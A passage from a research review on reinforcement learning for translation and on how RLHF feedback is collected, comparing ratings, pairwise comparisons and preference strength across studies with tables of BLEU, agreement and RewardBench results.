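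They also simulated choosing one word from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The best word earned a reward of 2, the ten words the system initially favoured earned 1, and all others earned 0. After 100,000 steps, the best word had become the system's first choice only if it had started in second place. Words that started below fourth place hardly moved even after a million steps. In the real translation system, when the reference word was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps where the system is already nearly right.

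Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the result depends on how much there is to learn. (Julia Kreutzer is also the first author of the 2018 study.) They used simulated BLEU rewards to train two German-to-English systems on TED talks. One had already learned from TED talks, and its score rose by only about half a point at most. The other had learned from general text, as in the 2018 study, and there the reward made a large difference:

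| Training of the general system | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus the running average | 24.53 |
| The same, with slightly more cautious sampling | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training, a related method, compares several samples of the same sentence. The constant reward made the system's output distribution more peaked than any of the useful rewards did, but brought no improvement. With a lower learning rate, it gained only 0.09 points. Subtracting the average reward helps because a plain BLEU reward reinforces even bad translations to some degree. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 also helped the general system, which lends some support to the 2018 study's cautious sampling.

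This answer is convincing for adapting a system to new material. It doesn't show that a reward learned from a few hundred human judgements works as well, because both the rewards and the final scores came from BLEU.

Three of the original critics later looked for ways to make the method work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) attributed its weak results to the size of the vocabulary, since a system has to try a word to find out its reward. Reinforcement learning added about 0.3 BLEU points on average over four language pairs when the vocabulary had 17,000 to 31,000 word fragments, and 1.2 when it had 1,000. The small vocabulary made the systems worse overall, so the researchers also tried keeping the full vocabulary and starting with word representations from the language model BERT, which are similar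 for similar words. Human evaluation confirmed that this improved the translations.

The same puzzle has since come up with language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect the Qwen model had already seen much of the benchmark. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that early checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model barely improved under random or correct rewards, while some runs from the middle of its training reached high accuracy with random ones. Both findings suggest training can bring out abilities a model already has, whatever the reward.

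In the 2018 study the reward clearly had some effect. The same system, adapted to the same talks, reached 27.8, 28.1 or 32.5 BLEU depending on the source of its rewards, and peakiness alone can't explain the largest gain, 5.5 points. Peakiness could explain part of the 1.1 points gained from human ratings, because the low temperature kept the system close to the translations it already gave the highest probability. A run with a constant reward would have shown how much.

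## What do the results mean for collecting feedback in later RLHF?

Developers of language models mostly collected comparisons, and the 2018 results give little reason to think this was a mistake. In the later test most similar to the 2018 study, ratings and comparisons produced about equally good reward models when annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. Some newer studies favor ratings, and others favor comparisons.

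### How comparisons became standard

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading a long article over more outputs. The reward model gave each output a score r, and the probability that people would choose output b was

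exp r_b / (exp r₁ + exp r₂ + exp r₃ + exp r₄).

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Ziegler and colleagues give their reasons for avoiding ratings in a single footnote. In early experiments, people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were "almost as useful" as ratings. The footnote gives no figures and cites neither the study of formats nor the eBay study. Elsewhere, Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Kreutzer and others as an example of learning a translation reward from another system's outputs, but that description fits the eBay study at least as well as the study of formats.

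Comparisons then became the usual choice. OpenAI used them for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and for general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Anthropic used them for a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

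### How reliable were those comparisons?

In their 2020 paper on offline reinforcement learning, Kreutzer and colleagues objected that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating their reliability. Taken literally, this is wrong, because two of the papers they name had reported how often people agreed. The later papers reported it too. The last column below shows agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

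| Task | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stories and Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Cheerful stories, 2019 | Researchers with labellers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researchers with labellers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labellers with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
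| InstructGPT, 2022 | A second group with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The lower figures are close to the alpha of 0.24 for the students who compared translations in 2018, although alpha treats ties differently. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and checked their agreement only afterwards.

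Agreement also depends on which outputs people compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one was a human-written reference and the other came from a weaker model. They agreed 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

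A narrower version of the objection holds up, which is that these rates don't show whether the same people would have rated the outputs less consistently. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of training models on open instruction data, reports agreement on both kinds of judgement for 119 examples. Pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a single output was acceptable. Their agreement on which of two outputs was better was 72%, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. The gap is hard to interpret, because two people will often agree that an output is acceptable if most outputs are.

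Labellers can also agree because they use the same shortcut. In the 2019 study, they preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the post, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were just checking for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

### The closest later test

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same chatbot responses. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and scored each one on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both as invalid but could not call a tie. Three to five people annotated most prompts.

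Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then kept only the three most similar answers for each prompt and dropped the 10% of prompts where even those were more than two points apart, on a scale from −3 to 3. This raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, where the average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings was 0.791 after similar filtering. But keeping the most similar answers guarantees higher agreement, much as removing disputed items did in the 2018 study. Without an unfiltered figure for the ratings, we can't tell from this study which format was more reliable.

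The same filter affects another of its findings. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up differences a five-point scale misses. Some of these preferences probably do reflect such differences. However, suppose five annotators see no difference and pick "slightly better" for one side or the other at random. At least three of them must pick the same side, so the three most similar answers will always agree. If there were only three annotators, all three would agree a quarter of the time.

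The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one on the ratings and several on the preferences. Plain Bradley-Terry training minimises

−log σ(r_c − r_r),

where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and σ turns their difference into a probability. A "scaled" version multiplies this loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. A "margin" version instead subtracts the strength inside σ, which pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong. RewardBench, the test, has 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse response, and measures how often the model gives the better one the higher score.

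| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Ratings beat plain preferences, as they had in 2018, but using preference strength in the scaled loss closed most of the gap. The remaining 0.3 points are too small a difference to matter when each model has only one score. The form of the loss clearly matters, since the margin version used the same information and gained nothing overall. Combining the formats worked best, but only the scaled loss improved on the regression model that training started from. The ranking also varied by subject, with plain Bradley-Terry scoring higher than regression on reasoning (97.9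 against 95.8) and lower on difficult chat comparisons (80.3 against 84.2).

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information in the labels. This suggests another reason the preference estimator did worse in 2018. Its labels recorded how many people chose each translation, but those people hadn't said how much better it was.

Wang and colleagues used one set of annotators, while the 2018 study used two groups. They also trained a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters on 6,766 pairs of chatbot responses, instead of a small network on 800 translations. Using the same annotators removes differences between groups, but the annotators chose between the responses just after scoring them, so their preferences weren't independent of their ratings. The two correlated at 0.90. Wang and colleagues call their work the first head-to-head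 comparison of the two kinds of reward model on matched data and don't cite the 2018 study, which had made such a comparison for translation.

### Recording how much better an answer is

The strongest argument for recording how strongly people prefer one answer to another is in Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025). Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, while B words two other answers slightly better. B wins two comparisons out of three, but most people would rather have A. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that two developers can agree on every comparison and still want different models, because they care about different prompts. Their comparison data would be identical, so no algorithm that uses only that data can pick the right model for both.

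Bradley-Terry models infer strength of preference from how often people choose each answer, but nearly everyone will reject both a spelling mistake and a dangerous error, so these rates barely distinguish the two. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The study collected over 25,000 of these judgements, and labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

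They used the judgements to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, training the difference between two responses' implied rewards to match the stated sum. On held-out pairs, it ranked the preferred response higher about as often as a model trained on plain preferences (51.6% against 51.1%). Its accuracy was higher than that model's when they weighted each pair by the sum (56.7% against 52.8%), but it did worse on matters of style. Its win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 5.9%, up from 3.8%. The gains are modest, and the weighted measure favours a model trained on those sums. The three checks of label quality didn't include agreement between labellers, so the old worry about inconsistent numbers remains.

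This also only weakly supports the 2018 ratings. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers still compared two responses, and the argument applies to five-point scales too, because a 4 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as a 2.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, address a more practical problem, which is that the usual weights for "slightly better" and "much better" are guesses. Their model learns where one grade ends and the next begins. If s is the difference between two rewards, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the learned limits of "slightly better", the probability of that answer is

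σ(ζ₂ − s) − σ(ζ₁ − s).

With limits of 0.5 and 1.5 and a difference of 1, this comes to about 0.24.

They trained three smaller language models on HelpSteer2 and its successor. Compared with plain Bradley-Terry training, the best version of their method cut one Llama model's RewardBench errors from 433 to 282. Compared with other methods that use preference strength, their method had the highest average in three of six combinations of model and dataset. With Llama on HelpSteer2 it scored 0.843, against 0.802 for the best alternative, but with the Zephyr model it scored 0.768 against 0.807. Preference strength seems worth collecting, but there is no settled way to train on it.

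### The same experts, both formats

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the experiment needed to answer the 2018 study's question about reliability. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities. After a two-day break, the same specialists compared pairs of the same paintings and could answer "tie".

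The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings). This measure favors comparisons, because each painting appeared in about 24 of them but received only one rating per expert for each quality. When Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences on the same pairs, comparisons still had the higher Krippendorff's alpha (0.373 against 0.309), but the conversion puts ratings at a disadvantage, as in Kreutzer's analysis. The experts also rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made the comparisons. Even so, this is better evidence on the two formats than the 2018 study, which used a separate group for each, though results for paintings may not apply to translations.

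Research on translation also offers some support. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and others in which annotators agreed more when they worked on two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

### Translation after 2018

Berger and colleagues tested their idea of getting preferences from post-edits using 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian machine translations that editors had checked and corrected where necessary. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, to imitate the corrected versions, to favour them over the originals, or to do both in that order. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a learned quality metric, used here without reference translations.

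| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Imitation | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Preferences only | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, particularly in Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the sentence. Preference training added a smaller but significant improvement. Imitation alone also made the uncorrected German translations more probable, since they share most of their words with the corrected ones. Preference training counteracted this effect.

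Post-edits require no extra work where editors already correct translations for publication. But editors had left 57% of the Russian translations unchanged, so these provide no preference. Berger and colleagues call post-edits reliable "by construction". That is plausible for the direction of the preference, but they didn't test whether a second editor would have made the same changes. They evaluated the results only with learned metrics, and used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training.

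Those metrics bring human scores back into translation training. XCOMET and MetricX are networks trained on scores and error annotations that people gave to translations in earlier evaluations. Berger and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Xu and others that used two such metrics to choose preferred translations from the outputs of two language models and a human reference. More recently, TranslateGemma was trained with MetricX as a reward. These metrics serve much the same purpose as the 2018 reward estimator, but they are trained on far more human data. Like the simulated judges of 2016 and 2017, a metric gives perfectly consistent preferences, but it also repeats its mistakes consistently.

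### Scales, ties, repeats and time

People can use a scale differently even when they have examples of each score level. The painting experts could look at reference paintings for every level while they worked, yet their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Subtracting each rater's mean removes the difference in averages, but removing the difference in spread requires Z-scores, which also divide by each rater's standard deviation.

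Comparisons avoid this problem, but they don't tie scores to fixed levels of quality. On RewardBench, the best HelpSteer2-Preference model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer who wants to discard every response below a certain quality is therefore better off with a model trained on ratings. Zhao and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and ordered the rest by comparison.

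Ties need a place in the model as well as on the form. One of Zhao and colleagues' methods adds a third outcome to Bradley-Terry:

P(tie) = ν · exp((q₁ + q₂)/2) / (exp q₁ + exp q₂ + ν · exp((q₁ + q₂)/2)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the two scores and ν reflects how readily people call ties. When two people choose the first item and twelve call a tie, the case that the 2018 loss handled badly, this model with ν set to 1 settles on a gap of about 0.43. Allowing ties does give people an easy way out. The painting experts' tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group.

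Repeating items is the only direct way to check whether people agree with themselves. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert, and the experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different labellers, which measures agreement between people but can't distinguish a careless labeller from one with unusual tastes.

The time needed to collect feedback depends more on the number of judgements than on their format. The painting experts spent about 7 seconds on each score and 8.5 on each comparison, but the comparisons took 108 hours in total and the ratings 7, because there were far more comparisons. Rankings from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.91 with the full group's ratings, while a ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the full group's comparisons. The three sets of ratings took about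 a fifth as long as the one set of comparisons. When annotation time is fixed, adding raters may therefore be better than switching to comparisons, if more qualified people are available.
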